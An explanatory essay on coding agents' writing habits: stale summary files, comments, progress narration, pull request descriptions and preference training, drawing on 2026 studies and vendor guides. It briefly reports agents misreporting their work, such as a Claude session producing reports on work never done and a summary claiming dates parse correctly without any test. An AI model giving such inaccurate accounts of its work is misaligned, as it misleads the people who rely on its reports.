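Suppose that a year after the invented fix, the team replaces JavaScript's `Date` with the newer `Temporal.PlainDate`, which counts months from one. Someone correctly removes the subtraction but leaves FIX_SUMMARY.md unchanged. Later a user reports a wrong date that has a different cause. An agent searches the project for "date parser" and finds the file, which lists "Subtracted 1 from the month" as the solution to a month error. The agent may well put the subtraction back, and a person in a hurry might do the same.

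The commit message for the original fix is just as old but less likely to mislead, because it describes one change on one date and remains true of that change. A file at the root isn't tied to a particular change or date, so readers tend to take it as a description of the project today.

Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) of IBM call the wider problem "Markdown Mayhem". They argue in a position paper that too many agents are updating too many Markdown files, which produces ambiguity, redundancy and a loss of authoritative truth. Their main concern is files that instruct agents, such as AGENTS.md, but the five notification documents show how summaries could have the same effect. If the team changes how it formats notifications, it may have to correct the template reference, the implementation account and the summary. If it misses one, the next reader will find contradictory descriptions and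 can't tell which is current without reading the code.

The position paper makes its argument without measurements, but Xu and Wu (2026) measured how outdated files affect agents in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

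That figure is probably too high for summary files. Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the text reaches the model. The harness delivers an instruction file as an instruction, whereas code arrives as tool output, which companies train models to rank lower. A summary file also arrives as tool output, so it should rank no higher than the code it contradicts. It ranks higher if someone copies it into CLAUDE.md or adds a line there telling agents to follow the project's documents. In the conflict Xu and Wu studied, adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

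An outdated line in an instruction file can also waste work without affecting the result. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and had agents fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents ran the old command in 78 of 80 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected line, an increase of a third, and in 19 of its 40 runs the first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents nearly always fixed the bug, so the maintainers would not have noticed the problem. No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

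The other two lines caused no measurable extra effort. Agents never acted on one of them because their tasks didn't require it. By the same logic, most old summaries probably do no harm until someone works on what they describe. Deleting the outdated test command saved Sonnet 5.5 no effort compared with leaving it in, because the model then had to work out how to run the tests itself. When a document contains something agents need, correcting it is better than removing it.

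Outdated documents are common enough to matter. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories, though only 64% of a checked sample were actually outdated. Summary files may well be outdated more often, since teams have less reason to maintain them. Agents are also unlikely to catch the error early. In Gao and Chen's sessions, agents ran a test within three steps of consulting a document 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other moments. They may have compared the document with the code in their reasoning, which the data don't include. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one complex project, reports that outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The code looked correct, and the errors were found only in testing.

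Some summaries are false from the start. One Cursor user describes a session in which Claude wrote no code but produced report after report on the work it had supposedly done. The tick in FIX_SUMMARY.md is a milder case, because the agent in the example never ran the parser to check that dates "now parse correctly".

### Useful notes and waste

Some people like the files. The developer who deleted hundreds of them had one colleague who loved them and another who was indifferent. A few users in the Cursor threads defended the files as a form of memory, and one team kept a single PROJECT_JOURNAL.md of design decisions and bug fixes for agents to read in later sessions. The team offered no measurements, but it is at least clear who such a journal is for and where to find it.

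Most cases are easier to judge if you ask who will read the text, how long they will need it and where they would look for it.

| Text | Reader | Needed until | Sensible place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress notes on an unfinished task | The agent's next session | The task is done | A notes file that stays out of version control |
| Plan for a large change | The developer who approves it | The change is merged | The pull request or a folder for plans |
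| Reason for a change | Reviewers and later maintainers | The code is no longer in use | The commit message |
| Deployment guide | Whoever runs the system | The procedure changes | One maintained document |
| Report on a finished one-line fix | The user | The user has read it | The chat window |

Plan files show that short-lived text can end up stored permanently in a repository. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 repositories for plan files in the folders that coding tools use for them. It found only 85, in ten repositories, with an average length of 876 words. Of these, 78 were committed once and never changed, and the researchers described most of the files as temporary task records. The search did not cover the root folder, where summary files usually end up, so it gives little indication of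 how many summary files developers commit.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that standing instructions to agents have a named owner, a reason for existing, an occasion for review and a condition for deletion. The same criteria could apply to the notes agents write. A progress file meets them easily because it belongs to the task, and someone can delete it when the task is done. FIX_SUMMARY.md has no reason to exist, since everything in it is already in the diff or the final message. Developers can write rules that block such files or send them to a dated folder, but people would still have no reason to read this one if it were moved.

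## Do agents write too many comments, and do the comments help them?

Some coding agents comment their code more heavily than people do, while others comment about as little as people. A comment that repeats the code is useless to a maintainer, but it can help the model that writes it work out the code that follows. Banning comments therefore makes some models' code worse.

### Three kinds of comment

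The corrected line in the invented date parser could have any of these comments above it:

```javascript
// Subtract 1 from the month
return new Date(year, month - 1, day);

// Date counts months from 0
return new Date(year, month - 1, day);

// Now fixed to handle months correctly
return new Date(year, month - 1, day);
```

The comment "Subtract 1 from the month" describes what the code does, which anyone who knows JavaScript can already see. *Commenting with Copilot* (2026), a study of comments that students wrote to get code from GitHub Copilot, divides such comments into "what" comments, which describe the intended result, and "how" comments, which describe the steps. Either kind can be useful above thirty dense lines, where it saves the reader from working out what they do together, but adds nothing above a single clear line.

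"Date counts months from 0" explains why the code subtracts 1. It is the only one of the three that would stop a maintainer from deleting the subtraction as a mistake.

A comment like "Now fixed to handle months correctly" records a change. A reviewer who has the old version on screen can follow it, but a later maintainer who never saw the bug can't tell what "now" refers to. The commit message is a better place for this information, and developers usually put it there. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) looked for the rationale behind code changes, including their goals, and found some in 61 of 63 commit messages and 42 of 49 pull requests, but in only 3 of 68 code comments.

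### Agents compared with people

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured the share of added lines in each pull request that were comments. The pull requests come from the same 2025 dataset as the emoji scores, and the analysis covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Author | Pull requests analysed | Median changed lines | Median share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 241 | 495 | 7.6% |
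| Copilot | 1,102 | 76 | 6.5% |
| Cursor | 571 | 96 | 4.2% |
| Codex | 4,570 | 63 | 0% |
| Devin | 1,224 | 61 | 0% |
| People | 1,225 | 52 | 0% |

The median share of comments can be zero even when people do write them, because small changes often contain none by chance. Suppose each added line has a 1 in 50 chance of being a comment. A change that adds 30 lines then has a 55% chance of containing no comments, so the median share for such changes is zero. A change that adds 500 lines nearly always contains a few, and the median share is close to 2%.

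The size of the changes may explain part of the gap in commenting between Claude Code and people, since Claude Code's changes were almost ten times as large, but it can't explain much of the gap between Copilot and Codex, whose changes were similar in size. In mid-2025, at least, only some coding agents commented heavily.

Docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers put at the top of functions, show less of a difference. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) counted lines of multi-line strings in pull requests to Python projects. Docstrings normally take this form, but so do other long texts, such as prompts for language models. Agents added 16.48 such lines on average and people added 15.79, a difference that could easily be chance. People removed 26.26 lines on average and agents removed 8.47. If that pattern holds for docstrings, agents may leave a project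 with more of them because they delete fewer.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found more comments in AI-generated files than in human-written ones. They took the human-written files from the same repositories, before the first sign of AI use, and matched them by language and approximate size. However, they identified the AI-generated files by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". This excluded any AI-generated file with no comments, which raises the AI group's average. Most of the code also came from general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, so a person may have pasted it in from a chat window.

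None of these comparisons sorts comments by kind, so a share of 7.6% could consist entirely of comments that give useful reasons or entirely of comments like "Subtract 1 from the month".

### Comments in over-long patches

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, provide some evidence on whether the comments are necessary. They compared agents' patches with the human-written reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. They kept only the patches that solved the issue, then removed new files, changes to tests and everything that wasn't Python. For each remaining patch they calculated

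bloat ratio = characters in the agent's patch / characters in the reference patch

For every model, more than 15% of successful patches had a ratio above 1.5. Newer models tended to write longer patches, and models that solved more issues did not write noticeably shorter ones. All the models ran in a research harness called mini-swe-agent, so comment rules in products such as Claude Code did not affect the result.

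Wang and colleagues used two other models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to identify the causes of the extra length in every patch that was longer than its reference. The models could assign several causes to one patch.

| Cause | Share of over-long patches |
|---|---|
| More code than necessary for the same logic | About 60% |
| Changes beyond the fix | 50–65% |
| Unnecessary checks and error handling | 20–30% |
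| Excessive documentation | 20–30% |
| Unnecessary abstraction | About 10% |

These figures are shares of patches, so they don't measure how much of the extra text was documentation. A patch with forty surplus lines of code and one surplus comment could count in both categories.

The definition of excessive documentation is also strict. It covers comments on obvious code, comments that record the change, and docstrings that the reference patch lacks. The judging models had instructions to treat the reference as the minimal, optimal solution, so an agent could lose marks for writing "Date counts months from 0" if the reference's author had not. On the other hand, the judges could file comments unrelated to the fix under "changes beyond the fix". The figure of 20–30% is therefore rough, but over-long patches clearly contain surplus code more often than surplus comments.

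### What the next agent gets from them

Later agents read the comments that earlier agents leave. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) suggests that the effect depends on the comment. A comment such as "Keep in sync with metrics/launch_rate.py" may direct an agent to a file it needs to change. A comment that paraphrases the next line of code gives the agent more to read without changing its behavior.

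Trivedi and Schmitt gave Claude Code the same tasks in a clean and a messy version of each repository. In one repository, the clean version had 8,205 more comment lines than the messy version, and the agent used 1.2% more input tokens in it. They then removed redundant comments, such as section banners, paraphrases and long docstrings on internal functions, until the gap was 223 lines. In new runs, the agent used 18.0% fewer input tokens in the clean version. In a second repository, which started with a gap of 1,281 comment lines, the agent went from using 1.3% more input tokens in the clean version to using 8.5% fewer.

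We would expect this if redundant comments use up tokens without giving the agent useful direction. Part of the saving came from shorter files, but in the first repository most of it remained after adjusting for file length. The results barely changed in two repositories where both versions already had similar numbers of comments.

Still, this is weak evidence, because there were only five runs per task after the clean-up and token use varies widely between runs. Across ten runs of the same task, the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. Trivedi and Schmitt conclude only that comments don't account for the savings they found in cleaner code.

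Some evidence suggests that comments giving reasons help agents, though it comes from instruction files rather than code. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), an agent pruned real instruction files, with and without comments explaining why each instruction was there. The pruned files then guided coding tasks, and judges found that the work met 44.2% of the requirements when the pruning agent had seen the reasons and 37.6% when it hadn't. Knowing why a line exists presumably helps an agent judge whether it can be removed, so the comment "Date counts months from 0" would help it see that the subtraction is needed.

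### Comments as working notes

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A comment the model writes above a function is therefore part of the text it uses to produce the function. A comment such as "Date counts months from 0" could help the model get a line right only if it comes before that line.

Some comments make sense only as notes of this kind. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), which examined how agents solve contest problems in different programming languages, describes a Gemma model that spent two turns working out a solution in comments before translating it into code. A Qwen model wrote a Java solution with 35 lines of code and 3,439 lines of comments.

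If models generally needed such notes, we might expect the best ones to write a lot of comments. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Talking to Itself While Coding* for 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of Python contest problems. They measured the share of each model's output tokens in comments or docstrings, and how often its first attempt passed all the tests.

Sixteen models solved at least 80% of the problems, and their comment shares ranged from 0.1% to 71.4%. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had the lowest share and solved 81.0%, while an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest and solved 81.5%. Most models also commented about as much on the problems they failed as on those they solved.

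The kind of comment didn't clearly matter either. Pan and colleagues used a language model to classify the comments written by 13 models. In all 13 models, comments that described the code outnumbered comments that gave reasons, although the descriptive group also included comments that named an algorithm or explained a variable. Stronger models gave reasons somewhat more often, but with so few models the pattern could be due to chance.

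Many recent models write out their reasoning separately before they answer, which should reduce the need for notes in the code. The paper's appendix includes results for two models with and without this prior reasoning. Claude Opus 4's comment share was 26.8% without it and 20.6% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 24.6% and 15.9%. Some comments may therefore have served as reasoning, but most remained when the model could reason elsewhere.

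Giving a model more time to reason made little further difference. The comment share of OpenAI's o1 fell from 58.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 50.1% at its highest, while o3-mini's stayed at about 45%. Comments that remain after extensive reasoning look more like a habit, or an explanation for the user, than like working notes. These comparisons are somewhat uncertain because the paper's definition of comment share doesn't specify whether a visible reasoning trace counts as output. If it does for some models, their shares are too low.

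### Giving a weak model a strong model's comments

Correlations like these can't show whether a particular comment helps, so Pan and colleagues ran an experiment. They used three strong models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7) and four weaker ones:

1. A strong model solves a problem and begins its solution with 5 to 15 lines of comments about the approach.
2. The researchers keep the comments and discard the code.
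3. They put the comments at the start of a weak model's answer, as if the weak model had written them, and let it continue.
4. They test the result and compare it with the weak model's success rate on the same problems without those comments.

They also tried altered and irrelevant comments. The table shows the average change across the 12 pairs of models, in percentage points.

| Text at the start of the answer | Change in success rate |
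|---|---|
| Comments from a correct solution | +17.2 |
| The same comments with the lines shuffled | +11.7 |
| Comments from a failed solution | No reliable change |
| Random text | −17.9 |
| Comments for a different problem | −20.8 |

One problem shows how a comment can help. A typist may have held down one key too long, and the program must count the words the typist could have intended. If the typed word is "sooonn", the four possibilities are "sooonn", "soonn", "sonn" and "sooon". Without help, the weak model Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the groups of identical letters, which gives 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. The strong model's comments gave the correct method, which is to add up the extra letters and then add one, so 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. With those comments, Qwen3-8B wrote a correct program.

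The result for failed solutions is less informative than it looks, because strong models mostly fail on hard problems, which the weak models had almost no chance of solving anyway. Pan and colleagues therefore took correct comments, changed one essential step and left most lines unchanged. This largely eliminated the benefit. CodeGeeX4-9B, for example, solved 26.4% of the problems without the strong model's comments, 52.3% with the correct comments and 28.4% with the altered ones.

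The wording of the comments mattered much less than their content. The two models tested on this did about as well with comments that were paraphrased or full of "maybe" and "I think" as with the original comments. Success fell by 5 to 7 points when general phrases replaced the specific algorithms and conditions. A comment such as "handle the month correctly" would probably be too vague to help.

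The effect also appeared outside contest problems, in a second experiment where the weak models had to write a complete class, a unit of code that groups data with functions, inside a real Java or C# repository. On the Java tasks, across all four models combined, correct comments turned 41 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Comments for a different task turned 18 failures into successes and 65 successes into failures. The C# results were less clear, partly because the weak models solved few of those tasks.

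### Asking for comments, and forbidding them

Pan and colleagues then tested whether weak models could improve by writing better comments themselves. They gave 14 models, including the original four weak ones, nine different instructions about comments. Of those four, only Qwen3-8B reliably improved under any instruction. It gained 4.4 points when told to write detailed comments, about 24% of the 18.1 points it gained from a strong model's correct comments. Two of the other models also tried writing a full plan before the code, and neither reliably improved. Instructions can make a model write more about its approach without helping it find the right one.

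One of the nine instructions banned comments entirely. It reliably hurt four of the 14 models, shown in the first four rows of this table. The other rows are a selection from the remaining ten.

| Model | Usual comment share | Usual success rate | Success rate under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 58.6% | 53.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 39.4% | 59.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
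| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.6% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.7% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 69.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 0.6% | 64.6% | 64.2% |

Pan and colleagues write that suppressing comments helps some models, but none of the gains was statistically reliable. The largest was 3.4 points, for GPT-OSS-120B. The evidence of losses is much stronger, and the losses occurred in models that usually comment a good deal. Qwen3 235B and MiMo-V2-Flash also comment heavily and lost little or nothing. However, comments still made up about a quarter of their output despite the ban, so we don't know how they would do if they stopped commenting.

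The ban made code shorter, cutting output by 21.8% on average across the 14 models. Mistral Small's output fell by 43% with no reliable change in its success rate, so most of the comments seem to have been unnecessary for a model like that.

Milder limits on comments lowered success rates less. GPT-5.4 Nano succeeded 57.0% of the time when it could write one short comment per block of code, compared with 46.1% under the full ban. Another instruction followed Google's Python style guide, which requires a docstring for every function and other comments only where the code isn't obvious. Under that rule, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did about as well as usual, but Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2 still did worse.

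### Should a project ban comments?

Projects usually ban comments so that maintainers don't have to read clutter. Pan and colleagues' results show that a ban may also remove notes the model uses while it works, but ordinary coding agents differ from the setup they tested in several ways that make a loss of 14.5 points unlikely.

Their ban covered comments, docstrings and "any explanatory text", so the models couldn't write a visible plan anywhere in the answer. An agent under a "no comments" rule can usually still plan in a message or in its separate reasoning. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) trains models to pause and reason in the middle of the code, in marked blocks separate from the code itself. A model trained this way would have less need to use comments as notes.

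The models in the experiment also had only one attempt at each problem. A coding agent can run the tests and try again if they fail, so after a worse first draft it may need an extra step rather than fail the whole task. Contest problems also often depend on finding the right algorithm, as in the "sooonn" example, while many everyday changes, including the date-parser fix, do not. The experiment with Java and C# classes only partly addresses this, because the models there wrote new code in one go instead of editing existing code, and that experiment did not include a ban.

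Most of the 14 models were also small or inexpensive. The results don't show how the larger models that people use for agentic coding would respond, so a team would have to test its own model. Pan and colleagues suggest running the same tasks with and without the ban and comparing the success rates.

An agent could also write comments while it works and delete the useless ones before committing. None of these studies tested that approach, but deleting a comment can't undo any help it gave while the model was writing the code. The agent would use some extra tokens and would have to recognise which comments a maintainer needs.

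For most projects, a rule about the kind of comment makes more sense than a ban. When Pan and colleagues told models to explain the reasons for their decisions, four of the 14 reliably improved and two got worse. When they asked for descriptions of what the code did, two improved and three got worse. Reasons have only a slight advantage here, but maintainers also need them. Claude Code's newer instruction to match the surrounding code allows comments that give reasons, at least in projects that already have them. A rule such as "explain why, don't restate the code, and put the history in the commit message" would keep "Date counts months from 0" and remove the other two comments on that line.

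## How much should an agent say while it works?

How much an agent should say in the chat window depends on whether anyone is watching. Developers also have to keep adjusting their instructions, because models become more or less verbose from one release to the next.

### Four kinds of narration

An announcement tells the user what the agent will do next ("Now I'll open the date parser"). A finding is something the agent has learned ("`Date` counts months from 0"). A celebration expresses delight ("🎉 All done!"). A closing report gives the result. A pull request description is also a closing report, but for a reviewer who may never have seen the original request.

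The value of each kind depends on who is reading, and a user who steps away may be gone for a long time. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, an engineer at Cognition describes going to bed while Claude Fable 5 worked and waking to find it had kept going for eight hours.

| Kind of narration | User who is watching | User who returns after eight hours | Script with no reader |
|---|---|---|---|
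| Announcement | A chance to stop a mistake before it happens | Nothing, because the step is over | Nothing |
| Finding | A chance to correct or redirect the agent | Useful if the closing report repeats it | Useful only in a commit or pull request |
| Celebration | Perhaps a pleasant tone | A delay before the result | Text that may break the script's parsing |
| Closing report | A short confirmation | The whole account of the work | A result in the format the script expects |

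Before the agent changes anything, its first announcement shows whether it has understood the request. Later announcements are less useful because they mostly repeat what the user can already see. Many harnesses list each file the agent opens and each command it runs.

If an agent makes 100 tool calls and writes a 30-word announcement before each, the user has 3,000 words to read, which takes more than ten minutes. At Opus 5.5's prices and 40 tokens per announcement, writing the announcements and resending them with each later request costs about 14 cents. The money hardly matters, but a user who gets used to skimming announcements will probably also skim the one message that contains a finding.

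Celebratory remarks take up the first line of the final message, where readers look for the result. Accuracy is a separate matter from tone. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that telling the model to check each claim against a tool result nearly eliminated invented status reports.

### Models get more talkative, then quieter

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "fact-based progress updates". In its current guide to all Claude models, Anthropic contrasts these with the "self-celebratory" updates of earlier models, and notes that recent models may skip the summary after a tool call and go straight to the next action. Despite its calmer tone in chat, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote the summary files that users complained about.

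Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tends to announce what it is about to do, often writes longer messages during agentic work than earlier models did, and comments more on its own corrections. Lowering the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, doesn't reliably shorten its replies.

Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than Fable 5, especially at high effort and over long chains of tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, it may write nothing for minutes at a time, and its final message may cover only the last step. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 also sometimes writes few updates and may start working without first describing what it is about to do. Anthropic lists progress updates among the differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so developers should retest any narration rule they wrote for Opus 5.

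OpenAI's models have also shifted between brevity and detail. In 2025, OpenAI warned that GPT-5.1 could be too concise in some cases and verbose in others. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes a more concise and direct default style. *Using GPT-5.6* says that the next model was more concise still, and that an old instruction such as "Be concise" could make its answers too brief. *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra then tended towards detailed responses with lists and tables. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise again, and *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to revisit their brevity instructions.

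These guides give no counts of words or messages. They mostly compare a model with its predecessors, so they show whether it says more or less than before, but not by how much, and we can't use them to tell whether Fable 5.2 says more than GPT-6.2 Astra. They are fairly credible about the direction of a change, since a vendor has little reason to invent a fault in a model it sells.

Some developers told talkative models to save all findings for the final response, and these old instructions can make a quiet model even quieter. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends deleting them before adding any request for updates.

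The harness can also cause the silence. Fable 5.1 returns its short notes between tool calls in a separate part of the reply, which is empty by default. Users see the notes only if developers switch them on and display them, for example as a status line. A long command can also leave the screen still, so Anthropic changed Claude Code to show a periodic sign of progress during long tool calls.

OpenAI's `text.verbosity` setting (low, medium or high) adjusts the length of replies separately from the amount of reasoning. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* reports that Cursor's early tests used this kind of tuning, together with more precise prompts, to balance status updates against clear code. A length setting doesn't control whether the model keeps findings and drops announcements, so developers still need a rule about content.

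### How an announcement can stop the work

OpenAI calls a short message before a tool call a preamble. Its *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (September 2025) advised developers not to ask for preambles, because GPT-5-Codex did not write them and asking would probably make it stop before finishing the task. A separate summariser produced progress updates instead.

A possible reason is that the agent loop ends the turn when a reply contains no tool call. If the model writes "I'll fix the month calculation now" and includes the edit in the same reply, the harness makes the edit and continues. If the reply contains only that sentence, the harness shows it to the user and stops without making the edit.

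This is an inference about Codex, but Anthropic describes the same failure in Fable 5. Late in a long session, the model occasionally ended a turn by saying what it would run next without running it. The suggested remedy is to have the model check its last paragraph before ending a turn and, if it contains a plan or a promise, do that work first.

Later Codex models can write updates on request, but OpenAI's advice about these updates is inconsistent. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* explains how to prompt that model and later ones for updates, yet one of its migration steps still tells developers to remove all requests for preambles because they may make the model stop early. That step is probably left over from earlier models, but a developer who wants preambles should check that the agent still finishes its tasks.

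OpenAI recommends that GPT-5.5 start multi-step tasks with a preamble of one or two sentences. The model may reason for a while before writing anything visible, and an early message makes the product feel more responsive without changing the work. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, noted in *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* that OpenAI's Codex app already did this, and that it made the model seem less like it had crashed during long tasks.

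### When to speak, and what to put first

For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests a rule that covers the whole task:

1. Before the first tool call, say in one sentence what you are about to do.
2. During the work, give a brief update only after an important finding or a change of direction.
3. At the end, begin with the outcome and put supporting detail after it.

Under this rule, a user who is watching can catch a misunderstanding at the start and hears about anything that might change their mind. The rule also implicitly rules out opening the final message with "🎉 All done!" Anthropic also says that examples of the desired style tend to work better than lists of things to avoid.

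Anthropic similarly advises that Opus 5 mention an earlier mistake only if it would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions. For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends leaving out details that wouldn't affect what the reader does next, instead of squeezing everything into fragments and abbreviations. An agent following this advice would keep "`Date` counts months from 0", because the user may know of other code with the same mistake, and would cut "Now I'll open the date parser" unless it is the opening sentence.

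These rules limit what the model writes, which seems safer than a fixed word limit. Anthropic once capped the text between Claude Code's tool calls at 25 words and removed the cap after coding quality fell.

A user who has been away needs a longer final message than one who has been watching. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6.2 Astra to treat the final answer as the user's first look at the work, because the interface collapses earlier updates when it shows that answer. Both vendors also warn that after hours of work, a model may use abbreviations and labels it made up along the way, which the user has never seen. Anthropic tells Fable 5 to drop that vocabulary, give the outcome, and then explain the one or two things it needs from the user. The model should choose clarity over brevity when it can't achieve both.

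Models can also misjudge what the user can see. Fable 5.1 may run a command to "show" the user its output in a product that hides command output. Anthropic suggests reminding the model that only it can see the result, so anything the user needs has to go in the reply. In its Codex prompt, OpenAI likewise tells the model to relay the important details of command output.

When an agent runs in a script, nobody will answer a question such as "Shall I apply this?" Anthropic's sample instructions for unattended work open by telling Fable 5.1 that the user is not watching and can't reply. Anthropic says this sentence accounts for much of the instructions' effect.

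### A tool for messages the user must see

A harness may summarise, collapse or hide what the model writes between tool calls. That is fine for routine progress, but not for a message the user needs to read word for word. For long unattended runs, Anthropic recommends a separate tool called `send_to_user`, which works as follows:

1. The developer defines a tool whose only input is a message, and explains in the system prompt when to use it.
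2. The model calls the tool in the same way as it would call one that edits a file.
3. The harness displays the message unchanged and returns a short acknowledgement to the model.
4. The agent keeps working, since its turn hasn't ended.

Suppose an agent is fixing several bugs overnight and discovers that the date parser has already affected customers. It could make this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_to_user",
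  "input": {
    "message": "The date bug put the wrong due date on 212 invoices. The next batch goes out at 06:00."
  }
}
```

This message would arrive too late to stop the next batch if the agent saved it for the final report. If the agent wrote it as an ordinary note between tool calls, it might appear in a collapsed list among a hundred announcements. The tool only solves the problem of displaying the message, and the developer would still need to send a phone alert to reach someone who is asleep.

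Anthropic suggests using the tool for finished work, progress updates with specific numbers, and direct answers to the user's questions during a run. Fable 5 rarely calls it unless the system prompt specifies when. The developer also has to forbid its use for narration, because filling the channel with messages like "Now I'll open the date parser" would make it no better than the ordinary one.

OpenAI describes a related tool that lets GPT-6.2 send the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The overnight agent could ask whether to correct the 212 invoices, then start on the next bug while it waits.

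### Long pull request descriptions

Reviewers have more pull requests to read. Willison cites a GitHub figure showing that merged pull requests tripled in less than a year, to 220 million a month in 2026. Claude Code and Copilot already wrote long pull request descriptions in the 2025 data that Watanabe and colleagues analysed. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can write heavily structured descriptions when given no guidance, but that a short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of habits to avoid.

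A long description can still leave out what the reviewer needs. In July 2026, Willison quoted the software engineer Kenton Varda, who had just banned AI-written pull request descriptions, commit messages and tickets on the team. Varda called them "worse than useless" for review because they described details that were easy to see in the code but didn't explain more broadly what the code was doing. Stetsenko makes a similar complaint about commit messages that summarise the diff.

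Willison has tried two solutions. Earlier in 2026, Claude Code did much of the coding for a security change to Datasette, an open-source data tool, but he wrote the description by hand, partly to make it more concise. By November, most changes to his projects came as pull requests from Claude Code or Codex, and he considered the agents "great at writing PR descriptions". Even so, he titled a November 9 post *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind* `<details><summary>`. Those HTML tags collapse text until the reader opens it.

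Those are HTML tags that fold text away. GitHub supports them in pull request descriptions, so the description of a larger change to date handling could look like this:

```html
All date parsing now goes through one function, because
three modules disagreed about how to count months.

<details>
<summary>Full description written by the agent</summary>

(Several screens of headings and lists)

</details>
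```

The reviewer sees the opening sentence and can click to read the rest. This saves reading time, but it meets Varda's objection only if the visible sentence explains the purpose of the change. A person, or the agent if specifically instructed, still has to write that sentence.

The fold also works only where software interprets the tags. Some projects have GitHub copy the description into the commit message when merging a change, and anyone who reads the history in a terminal then sees the whole text, tags included. An agent that fetches the raw description has to process all of it too, so folding gives people less to read but not later agents.

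### The date-parser messages, rewritten

In the invented example, the agent finished with "🎉 All done! The off-by-one error is gone and your date parser now works perfectly!" The table gives replacements for each kind of reader. In the third column, the fix is one of several overnight tasks, because a one-line fix alone would not need an eight-hour unattended run.

| Moment | User who is watching | User who returns after eight hours | Script |
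|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first tool call | "I'll find out why `parseDate` returns the wrong month, then fix it and commit." | The same sentence, in case the user is still there | No message |
| On finding the cause | "`Date` counts months from 0, but `parseDate` passes them counted from 1." | The same sentence, as a status line | No message |
| At the end | "Fixed and committed. I haven't run the tests." | "`parseDate` no longer returns dates a month late, and I've committed the fix. JavaScript's `Date` counts months from 0, so the function now subtracts 1. I haven't run the tests. Dates saved before the fix may still be wrong. Should I look for them?" | `{"status": "fixed", "tests_run": false}` |

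The user who watched the agent work already knows the cause, so the final message doesn't repeat it. The user who was away gets the result first, then the cause, then a question to answer. The script gets two values it can check without parsing English.

If the agent opens a pull request, it can use the terse colleague's two-line commit message as the title and description. The description is then short enough that it doesn't need a collapsible section.

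## How does preference training reward decorated answers?

Preference training can make a model do something almost every time even if raters only mildly prefer it. This follows from the mathematics of the method, and experiments with bold text and lists show the same tendency. There is good evidence that people favour long, structured answers in chat, but much less that they like emojis or that graders score code higher when it has more comments.

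### From votes to scores

To turn raters' choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. In the version that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If we know the probability p, we can solve for the difference in reward:

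r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters see pairs of equally good answers, one with ticks and headings and one without, and choose the decorated answer 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. A reward model that gives decorated answers this bonus correctly reproduces the raters' preference.

### From scores to habits

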